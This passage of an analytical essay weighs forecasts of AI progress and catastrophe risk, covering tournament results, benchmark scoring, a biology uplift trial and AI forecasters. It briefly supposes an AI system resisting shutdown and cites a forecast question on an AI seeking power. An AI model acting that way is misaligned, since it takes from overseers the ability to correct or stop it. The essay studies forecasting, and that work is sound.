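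| The same finding by evaluators | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least 5% to extinction from AI | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters give over 90% to a technology that could cause extinction existing by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That makes sense if only important new evidence would change their minds, as Rosenberg and colleagues think likely. But the question doesn't identify that evidence, and it has the same weakness as reciprocal scoring, because a group can change its mind for bad reasons.

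The question about evaluators was the best one for bringing the two sides together, but learning its answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Two popular topics, whether US growth would average at least 4% and whether the government would require testing before AI systems are released, made no difference to the median person in either group.

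Each participant's own best crux looks somewhat better. It was worth about 5% of an oracle for the median concerned participant and almost 10% for the median sceptic. I expect these figures are too high, because most of the forecasts took about ten minutes and the largest of several dozen rough estimates is usually large partly by chance.

Mathematics partly explains why so little of the gap would close. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast above 1%. Dramatic events would have larger effects, but the sceptics thought them very unlikely. The median sceptic, for example, gave only a 0.25% chance to two AI disasters with large and growing death tolls by 2030, which would raise that sceptic's forecast to 1.3%. The two sides might also interpret the same result differently. If an AI system resists shutdown,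 a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic pictures something harmless that technically meets the criteria.

The other reason is that much of the disagreement between the groups is about what happens well after 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics).

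### Milestones within two years

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. Organisers would track how well machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets do, and try to use these records to weight longer-range forecasts. The scoring is straightforward, and forecasters would find out quickly when they were wrong. The review warns that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on distant, vague ones, and it considers the weighting an open problem.

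Most of the indicators Sarma and colleagues propose are about what AI can do, how much companies spend on it, or how much it adds to the economy. One example is whether AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. These indicators suit the review's main question of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work as well as people. They are less useful for judging risk, because people who agree about what AI can do can still disagree about harm.

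The adversarial collaboration is a good example. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people's thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires AI that powerful, dividing each group's risk estimate by these numbers gives a rough chance of catastrophe once it exists:

Sceptics: 0.12% / 90% = 0.13%

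Concerned: 20% / 88% = 23%

Medians don't strictly divide like this, and it also matters how early in the century such AI arrives. Still, disagreement about whether it arrives by 2100 explains almost none of the gap. A tournament on capability could show who understands the pace of progress, but not much about who is right on the rest. The XPT's early results are consistent with this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions, despite their disagreement about extinction.

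Testing views on harm requires questions about how AI systems behave, whether safeguards hold after release, and how people respond when something goes wrong. One of the collaboration's questions was whether, by 2030, a developer would try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million because it had sought power. The concerned group's median forecast was 30% and the sceptics' was 5%. A yes would favor the concerned group by 6 to 1, and a no would favor the sceptics by 1.36 to 1. The answer could tell us a lot about which group better understands AI behavior, but it would hardly change the sceptics' estimate of the risk. Even after a yes, the median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at only 0.2%.

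Shorter deadlines make questions like this less informative. If the chance of such an event is the same every year, forecasts of 30% and 5% over seven years become about 10% and 1.5% over two. If the event hasn't happened after two years, that result favors the sceptics by only 1.09 to 1. A two-year tournament about harm would therefore need many such questions, about failures that don't all have the same cause.

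## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how AI systems would do on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The best system at the time solved about 7% of the competition maths problems in one benchmark, MATH. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best system reached 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams, they expected 57% and the best system scored 67.5%. They were slightly too optimistic about a third benchmark, which tests whether a system can recognise images altered to fool it.

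Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and compared their accuracy with that of several groups' forecasts. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did best, with Steinhardt a close second. The AI experts from the XPT were next, followed by the superforecasters, who had expected slower progress. The forecasters he had originally commissioned came last.

### The XPT's first results

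By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Four were about well-known tests of AI: MATH, MMLU, the reading comprehension benchmark QuALITY, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading maths contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group assigned to what happened.

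| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The superforecasters gave these results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The Olympiad forecasts score as follows if we treat the question as a simple yes or no:

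Superforecasters: Brier (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95; log −ln 0.023 = 3.77

Experts: Brier (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84; log −ln 0.086 = 2.45

Both groups did badly, since a forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69. The log score again separates small probabilities more clearly than the Brier score does. The groups' log scores differ by 1.32, which is the natural logarithm of the 3.7 in the table.

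The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on all four AI results, but the two groups were almost equally accurate overall when the experts were forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, and their larger errors on green technology may help explain why they were not clearly more accurate overall.

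Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 40 unlikely events, and only one of them happens. Her Brier scores add up to 0.81 + 39 × 0.01 = 1.20, while a rule that gives every event 0% gets a total of 1. The rule's score is better because it is lower, even though the rule was completely wrong about the only event that happened. "No change" would have been a terrible forecast for any of the four AI results, so this rule's good average score is of little use in deciding how to forecast AI.

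The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. The medians did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and they did not beat the trend rule. A median works well when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors largely cancel. It helps much less when most people are wrong in the same direction, as they were about AI.

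Experts and skilled forecasters did outperform educated members of the public who answered the same questions. The public group scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest gives a more favorable picture, at least for benchmarks. It collected forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about where AI would be at the end of 2025. The organisers promoted it through Twitter, their mailing list and their own networks, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the final results.

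The 421 respondents were not typical of AI researchers, let alone the public. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

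| Question, for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
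| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were roughly right. The respondents correctly expected large gains in a single year, although their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later.

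The FrontierMath forecast looks like the most accurate of all, but partly because of when the survey took place. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath. That was already above the median forecast made before the announcement, which was for a date a year later. The overall median was 40%, and a combined median always lies between the medians of its groups, so the median after the announcement must have been at least 40%. The overall figure therefore combines earlier forecasts that were far too low with later ones that were about right or too high.

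Two of the biggest misses also started from old figures. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. Applying this growth to Epoch AI's figure gives about $22 billion, so the old starting figure accounts for around 40% of the shortfall. The rest is forecasting error, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

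Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median probability of a higher rating was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI lists all three as having happened. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for forecasting 50% every time. But this depends heavily on the weapons question, which AI Digest had earlier said it couldn't resolve because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Without that question, the average is a respectable 0.14.

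Forecasters have sometimes overestimated the effects of AI. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected the number of Americans who name technology as the country's top problem to grow four- or fivefold, but it grew much less. In a separate study, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory trial. Most of the mistakes in the AI Digest survey were about things with less data behind them than benchmarks, and Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on these.

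### Forecasts for 2026

AI has already passed several of the many forecasts that the experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel made for the end of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer who took part in the panel, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened by October. He reports that in 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, and AI reached 53% a year early.

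Revenue also grew faster than the superforecasters expected. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the companies passed $100 billion in July. The miss on workplace use was smaller. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

The panel has also forecast time horizons, a measure developed by the AI evaluation group METR. An 80% time horizon of three hours means an AI system succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters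 and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. He thinks the leaders were only slightly wrong, and that anyone who assumed what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. The aggressive scenario *AI 2027* also does well in his comparison.

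The evidence for the first part of this ranking is fairly good, since it fits the XPT results, but it doesn't fit the time horizon forecasts, where the superforecasters' median was slightly higher than the experts'. The verdict on company leaders is harder to assess. Experts and superforecasters gave numbers in answer to set questions, while leaders mostly made predictions in interviews and essays, on subjects they chose and without criteria for deciding whether the predictions were right. Leaders also see unreleased models, so a good record might reflect inside information more than good judgement. An event that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as predicted, which may not be a small error.

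It is also too early in October to count how many of these forecasts were too low and how many were too high. Most of them are about the highest score or longest time horizon reached by 31 December, and a record can only go up, so until the year ends we can only know that such a forecast is wrong if it was too low. Forecasts that AI has already passed are still wrong, but others may yet prove too high. Todd thinks his own forecast for AI revenue, $225 billion by the end of the year, might be one of them.

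### The maths problem expected in 2054

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences were asked when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

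The researchers expected to wait about 30 years but waited less than two. That gap alone doesn't show how bad their forecast was, because a median date doesn't specify how much probability someone gave to an early result. Suppose a researcher thought the yearly chance of a solution was constant, with a 50% chance of one by mid-2054. That is a chance of about 2.3% a year, or 4% by September 2026. The log score for 4% is 3.2, between the experts' and superforecasters' scores on the Olympiad. A researcher who thought a solution was almost impossible before 2040 would score far worse, even with the same median.

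Todd himself gave only a 7% chance that this would happen by December 2027. He had thought the gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights might be larger. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in maths. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### How forecasts do on other subjects

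These results matter more because people are not equally bad at forecasting everything. *The knowability of the future* (2026), by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, examined about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms and found that events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. NEWSru.co.il's report on the study, *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), gives the exact number as 1,014,122 and the period as ten years. The platforms were Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability.

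The probabilities were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through the time a question was open. They improved as the event approached, mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

The economist Alex Tabarrok was impressed. "Can't beat that," writes Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is too easy a test. In a sport without draws, a market that gave every team a 50% chance would pass it perfectly. Decker prefers the Brier score, which splits into three parts:

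Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate the first two, group together all forecasts of the same probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency, so it rewards forecasters for separating likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and equals *f*(1 − *f*) if a fraction *f* of them happened. Compare the 50% market with one that confidently names a winner for every match and is wrong 1% of the time:

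Always 50%: 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25

Names the winner: 0.0001 − 0.2401 + 0.25 = 0.01

The second market is slightly worse calibrated but far more useful. Decker's analysis suggests that real prediction markets pass this harder test too. They consistently beat the alternative forecasts he compared them with, except sports betting odds, which come from another market.

On the million questions, the platforms gave probabilities that were too high for events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for events involving elections, according to NEWSru.co.il. This is compatible with the underestimates of AI, because technology is a much broader category than AI benchmarks. Also, a typical yes-or-no question asks whether something new will happen by a deadline, which tempts people to overestimate the probability. The XPT's participants made that sort of mistake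 about hydrogen and carbon capture. So a general reluctance to believe in new technology can't explain the underestimates of AI.

### How many separate mistakes?

The four XPT results on AI were not independent. Advances in language models drove all four, and someone who underestimated those advances would probably be wrong about all of them. Multiplying the ratios in the first table, which would favor the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. If the results depended only on those advances, together they would favor the experts' view about as much as a single question does, or by between 2 and 4 to 1.

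Forecasters seem to treat different measures of AI progress as related. AI Digest found that the answers to most of its questions were positively correlated, so someone who gave a high forecast for one indicator tended to give high forecasts for the others. Todd's examples also overlap, because better models raise FrontierMath scores, programming scores and time horizons together, and probably revenue too.

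It is fairer to count periods than questions. Forecasts were too low for 2022, too low in the XPT's results up to 2025, about right on benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, and too low for 2026. If a forecaster's medians were unbiased and the four periods were independent, there would still be a 31% chance (5/16) that at least three were too low. The periods overlap, so the pattern is even weaker evidence of bias.

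The size of the errors is harder to attribute to chance, at least for some groups. The experts in the XPT gave the four AI results an average probability of about 25%, and events with that probability happen often. The superforecasters gave them about 10%, and the researchers in the 2024 survey may have given about 4% to a major maths result by September 2026. Either could be bad luck, but Steinhardt's forecasters had already greatly underestimated progress in maths in 2022, and bad luck becomes a less convincing explanation each time forecasts about the same subject turn out too low.

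### The wrong scale or the wrong trend

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. One is that he misread benchmark scores. If AI improves steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so AI can make a lot of progress while its scores are still low. Scores can't exceed 100%, so a better scale for the whole range is the log-odds, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) for a score *s*. Progress that is steady on this scale looks slow near 0%, fast in the middle and slow again near 100%.

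FrontierMath shows how much difference this makes. The best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% in December 2025. Extending that rise for another nine months gives:

Straight line in percentage points: 67% by September 2026

Straight line in log-odds: 89% by September 2026

The actual score was 94%, so someone who used the right scale would have come much closer. But this result depends on the starting point. Forecasts that start from o3's 24% in December 2024 give about 55% on either scale, which is far too low.

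Misreading the scale can't fully explain the errors. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey knew that benchmark scores tend to rise quickly in the middle of the range, but when they applied this to SWE-bench Verified, their forecasts were too high. People also underestimated revenue and time horizons, which have no upper limit that could distort forecasts.

Todd also attributes his low forecasts to extrapolating the wrong trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued. Choosing a midpoint was reasonable at the time, since a short burst of progress often fades. This approach would also explain why so many forecasts were too low at once.

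The LEAP forecasts of time horizons fit this explanation well. To grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April to the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of the year, horizons would have to double about every seven months. That matches the long-run trend METR published in March 2025, based on models going back to 2019. But METR had already noted that horizons seemed to be doubling faster in 2024 and 2025, perhaps every four months. At that pace, 1.5 hours would become 6.4 hours by the end of 2026, close to Todd's forecast.

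By April 2026 the panel had seen another year of rapid progress, so uncertainty about whether the faster trend would last was a weaker excuse. The experts even seem to have expected a slowdown from the seven-month pace. Starting from 3.4 hours, that pace would bring AI to eight hours around September 2027. When asked when AI would reach eight hours, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen in 2030 or earlier, while the median superforecaster said 2028.

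## Does short-term accuracy show whose risk estimate to trust?

The XPT's experts were closer than its superforecasters on all four AI results. The AI specialists among those experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2.13%. The experts' short-term accuracy would be a reason to trust the 12% if people who are more accurate on questions we can check also tend to be more accurate on questions we can't.

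People often trust someone's judgment on one kind of question because they have been accurate on another. This is often reasonable, but only under certain conditions. One is that the answers to both kinds of question depend on the same causes. A builder whose last ten quotes were accurate understands materials and labor, so his quote for the next job is worth taking seriously. His record is much weaker evidence about whether the house would survive an earthquake.

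Separating skill from luck also requires enough resolved questions. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* compares most forecasting questions to a match between two top teams, where even a superb forecaster can do little better than give the favorite 60%. Suppose she gives 60% every time and a rival gives 50%. If 60% is right, her expected Brier score is 0.24 and the rival's is 0.25. After 38 matches, the number of XPT questions that have resolved, the rival would still have the better score more than a fifth of the time. Her expected lead would take nearly 400 matches to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

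Finally, the skill has to last. Superforecasters as a group stayed ahead of other people for several years, but individual rankings are less stable. Metaculus runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions. Only two of ten top human forecasters in the spring 2026 cup were in the top ten again partway through the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

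### The test in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the XPT partly to test this inference. Once 38 questions had resolved, it scored the participants, sorted them into four groups by accuracy, and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving extra weight to the more accurate participants would therefore not have consistently raised or lowered the estimates.

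This rules out a strong link but could easily miss a moderate one. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The accuracy scores also contain luck, which makes any correlation with them look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation, a true correlation of 0.3 will show up as only 0.15. Skill may well account for less here, because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and such questions do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

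The mix of subjects could also hide a link, because people who were right to expect fast progress in AI may have lost their advantage on the green technology questions. Scoring people on AI alone would avoid this problem but leave only four questions, which overlap.

The test also can't detect skill that brings estimates closer to the truth without making them higher or lower overall. Suppose the true risk is 3%. Careful forecasters, who also do better on short-run questions, give between 2% and 4%, while careless ones give anything from 0.1% to 30%, with as many too low as too high. Short-run accuracy would then be an excellent guide to accuracy about the risk, but the correlation between short-run accuracy and the size of the risk estimate could still be zero. So the XPT result doesn't show that good short-run forecasters are bad at judging existential risk, but it does mean that we can't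 yet use their scores to settle whether the worried or the unworried participants are right.

We should learn more from some of the questions that resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about existential risk and superintelligent AI, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result would favor the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. The institute will also be able to check whether people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over eight. That would test one step of the inference, although 2100 would still be 70 years away.

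### A laboratory trial

Biology offers a closer match between a question that can be checked and a risk that is hard to check. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading language models. The main measure was completion of three core tasks, which 5 of 76 people managed with the internet alone and 4 of 77 managed with language models as well.

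The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before anyone knew them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
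| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All the forecasts for people with language models were clearly too high. If each of these people had a 27% chance of success, 4 or fewer of the 77 would succeed in only about one in a million trials. Even with the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen in only about one in 280.

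The superforecasters were closest to both results, but their advantage is less clear on how much the models helped, which matters most for AI risk. Judging by the medians, which are only a rough guide, the superforecasters expected the models to add about 8 percentage points to the success rate, doubling it, while the virologists expected them to add 10, an increase of only a third. When Hong and colleagues pooled data from all the tasks, they estimated that language models raised success on the core tasks by about a third, with a plausible range from a 31% fall to more than a doubling. The superforecasters' main advantage was a better understanding of how hard novices would find the work, with or without AI.

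The groups of forecasters were also small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. However, when Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasts, the same ranking appeared more than three-quarters of the time.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% among all forecasters and 0.18% among the 15 whose forecasts about the trial were most accurate. One would expect this difference if people who overrate AI's usefulness in the laboratory also overrate the danger.

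This is weak evidence, however. The middle half of all the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, and the middle half for the 15 most accurate forecasters ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, so the two ranges are nearly the same. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters and none were virologists, whereas superforecasters made up only 39% of the full sample. The lower median may therefore reflect the group's makeup more than its understanding of the trial. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the top 20% as the most accurate group was arbitrary.

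After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters also considered a hypothetical trial with newer models, in which 25% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. Under that scenario, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. They evidently considered the trial relevant but thought a fivefold improvement in the laboratory would only about double the risk. The rest presumably depends on things the trial didn't measure, such as whether anyone tries to cause an outbreak and whether someone stops them.

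A trial can also be a poor measure of how useful the models are elsewhere. METR (2026), which helped with this one, warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects. For instance, 40% of the participants with language models never showed them a picture, though doing so might have helped the participants find their mistakes. AI companies also released four new leading models while the trial was running. The forecasters expected newer models to help only a little more, with 7% of people succeeding in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so a repeat would also test their forecasts again.

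The groups' accuracy ranking on the trial is the reverse of their ranking on AI benchmarks. In both cases the superforecasters expected less of AI than the experts did. That made them the least accurate on benchmarks, where AI did better than almost everyone expected, and the most accurate on the trial, where it did worse. Someone who always gives low numbers for AI would have the same record without being especially good or bad at forecasting. A longer record would help only if it included results both above and below expectations.

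### The argument over deference

People who object to deferring to superforecasters on AI usually begin with the superforecasters' predictions of AI benchmark scores, which were too low. They argue that a track record should count only in the field where someone earned it, and that the superforecasters' record on AI is poor. We trust mathematicians about maths because their field weeds out people who keep getting it wrong, but geopolitical tournaments don't select for accuracy about AI. Todd adds the superforecasters' forecast of AI revenue, which was also too low and is harder to dismiss as an artificial test.

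Some critics who have discussed AI with superforecasters also report that many didn't know the main reasons for expecting a catastrophe, or weren't interested in them, and relied instead on the fact that new technologies have hardly ever threatened human extinction. If very capable AI is more like a new intelligent species than a new technology, this is the wrong base rate to use, and skill at working with base rates won't fix that.

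Defenders reply that someone who mispredicted benchmark results may still forecast harm well. A benchmark measures what a model can do in a test, whereas harm also depends on how people use the model, how quickly it spreads and how governments respond. Nobody has a proven record of forecasting all of these factors together.

The laboratory trial illustrates the gap. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet in the trial that summer, leading models made no significant difference to how many novices finished the core tasks. Todd also grants that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

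The complaint about the wrong comparison is partly circular, because much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether AI resembles a new species. The complaint is stronger against a superforecaster who has never considered that question than against one who has considered it and disagrees.

But the defenders' reply also weakens the case for deference, because if someone's errors about AI benchmarks are a poor guide to their judgement of harm, their accurate forecasts of elections and the price of gold can't be a much better guide.

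How far the benchmarks should move anyone depends on how closely progress and harm are linked. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the XPT's two estimates of catastrophe by 2100, 12% and 2.13%, are equally likely to be right, so her own estimate is their average, 7.1%. Say the AI results favor the experts' view of AI progress by 3 to 1, which gives that view a 75% chance of being the better one. Let *c* be the chance that whichever group is right about progress is also right about risk. The chance that 12% is the right estimate is then

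0.75*c* + 0.25(1 − *c*)

| *c* | Chance that 12% is right | Her new estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 50% | 7.1% |
| 60% | 55% | 7.6% |
| 80% | 65% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 75% | 9.5% |

Even if the link were perfect, the benchmarks would raise her estimate by only about a third. The real link is probably much weaker, since both sides of the adversarial collaboration expected very capable AI by 2100 but still disagreed enormously about the risk. The benchmark misses are a good reason to question the superforecasters' 2.13%, but not to replace it with the experts' 12%.

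### AI forecasters reach parity

People now make the same inference about forecasts from AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, asks AI systems for the probabilities of future events, so the answers can't be in the systems' training data, as Epoch AI points out. The benchmark includes "market" questions, taken from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

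In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, meaning that a statistical test couldn't rule out equal accuracy. If the top system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would turn up 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. A test can miss a real difference when there isn't enough data, so 14% is rather weak support for equality.

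Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute still considers the results more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts all come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams, which did better than individuals in earlier experiments. AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison needs a statistical adjustment, and the institute agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

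Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, before the July result, some superforecasters worried that one of the many systems tested would eventually match them by luck. For example, if 20 weaker systems each have an independent 5% chance of matching the superforecasters' score, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

AI systems may also do well by copying market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that reliably beat the market price. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so this weakness isn't limited to AI. Copying would be less useful for forecasting an AI catastrophe by 2100, because traders would have to wait decades to be paid,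 which would make any market price a poor guide.

The objection about old human forecasts does not apply to a more recent comparison. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. Given the variation between questions, this gap means almost nothing (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that in 2025 he thought AI was well behind the best human forecasters, but he now thinks it is close. Although he works with an AI forecasting company, he calls recent tournaments more like exhibitions than strict tests.

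So AI systems are probably about as good as top human forecasters on short-run questions. AGI Friday suggests they tie because most such questions are so noisy that nobody can do much better than a simple rule. If so, people and AI systems could tie even if one of them understood the world much better, and the difference might appear only on questions where understanding matters more.

### What AIRO adds

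The Forecasting Research Institute cites ForecastBench as one reason to take seriously the risk forecasts in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which runs every week. AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Each model does its own web research, then gives its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. AIRO publishes the median of the four answers, weighted equally.

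| Chance of an AI catastrophe | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

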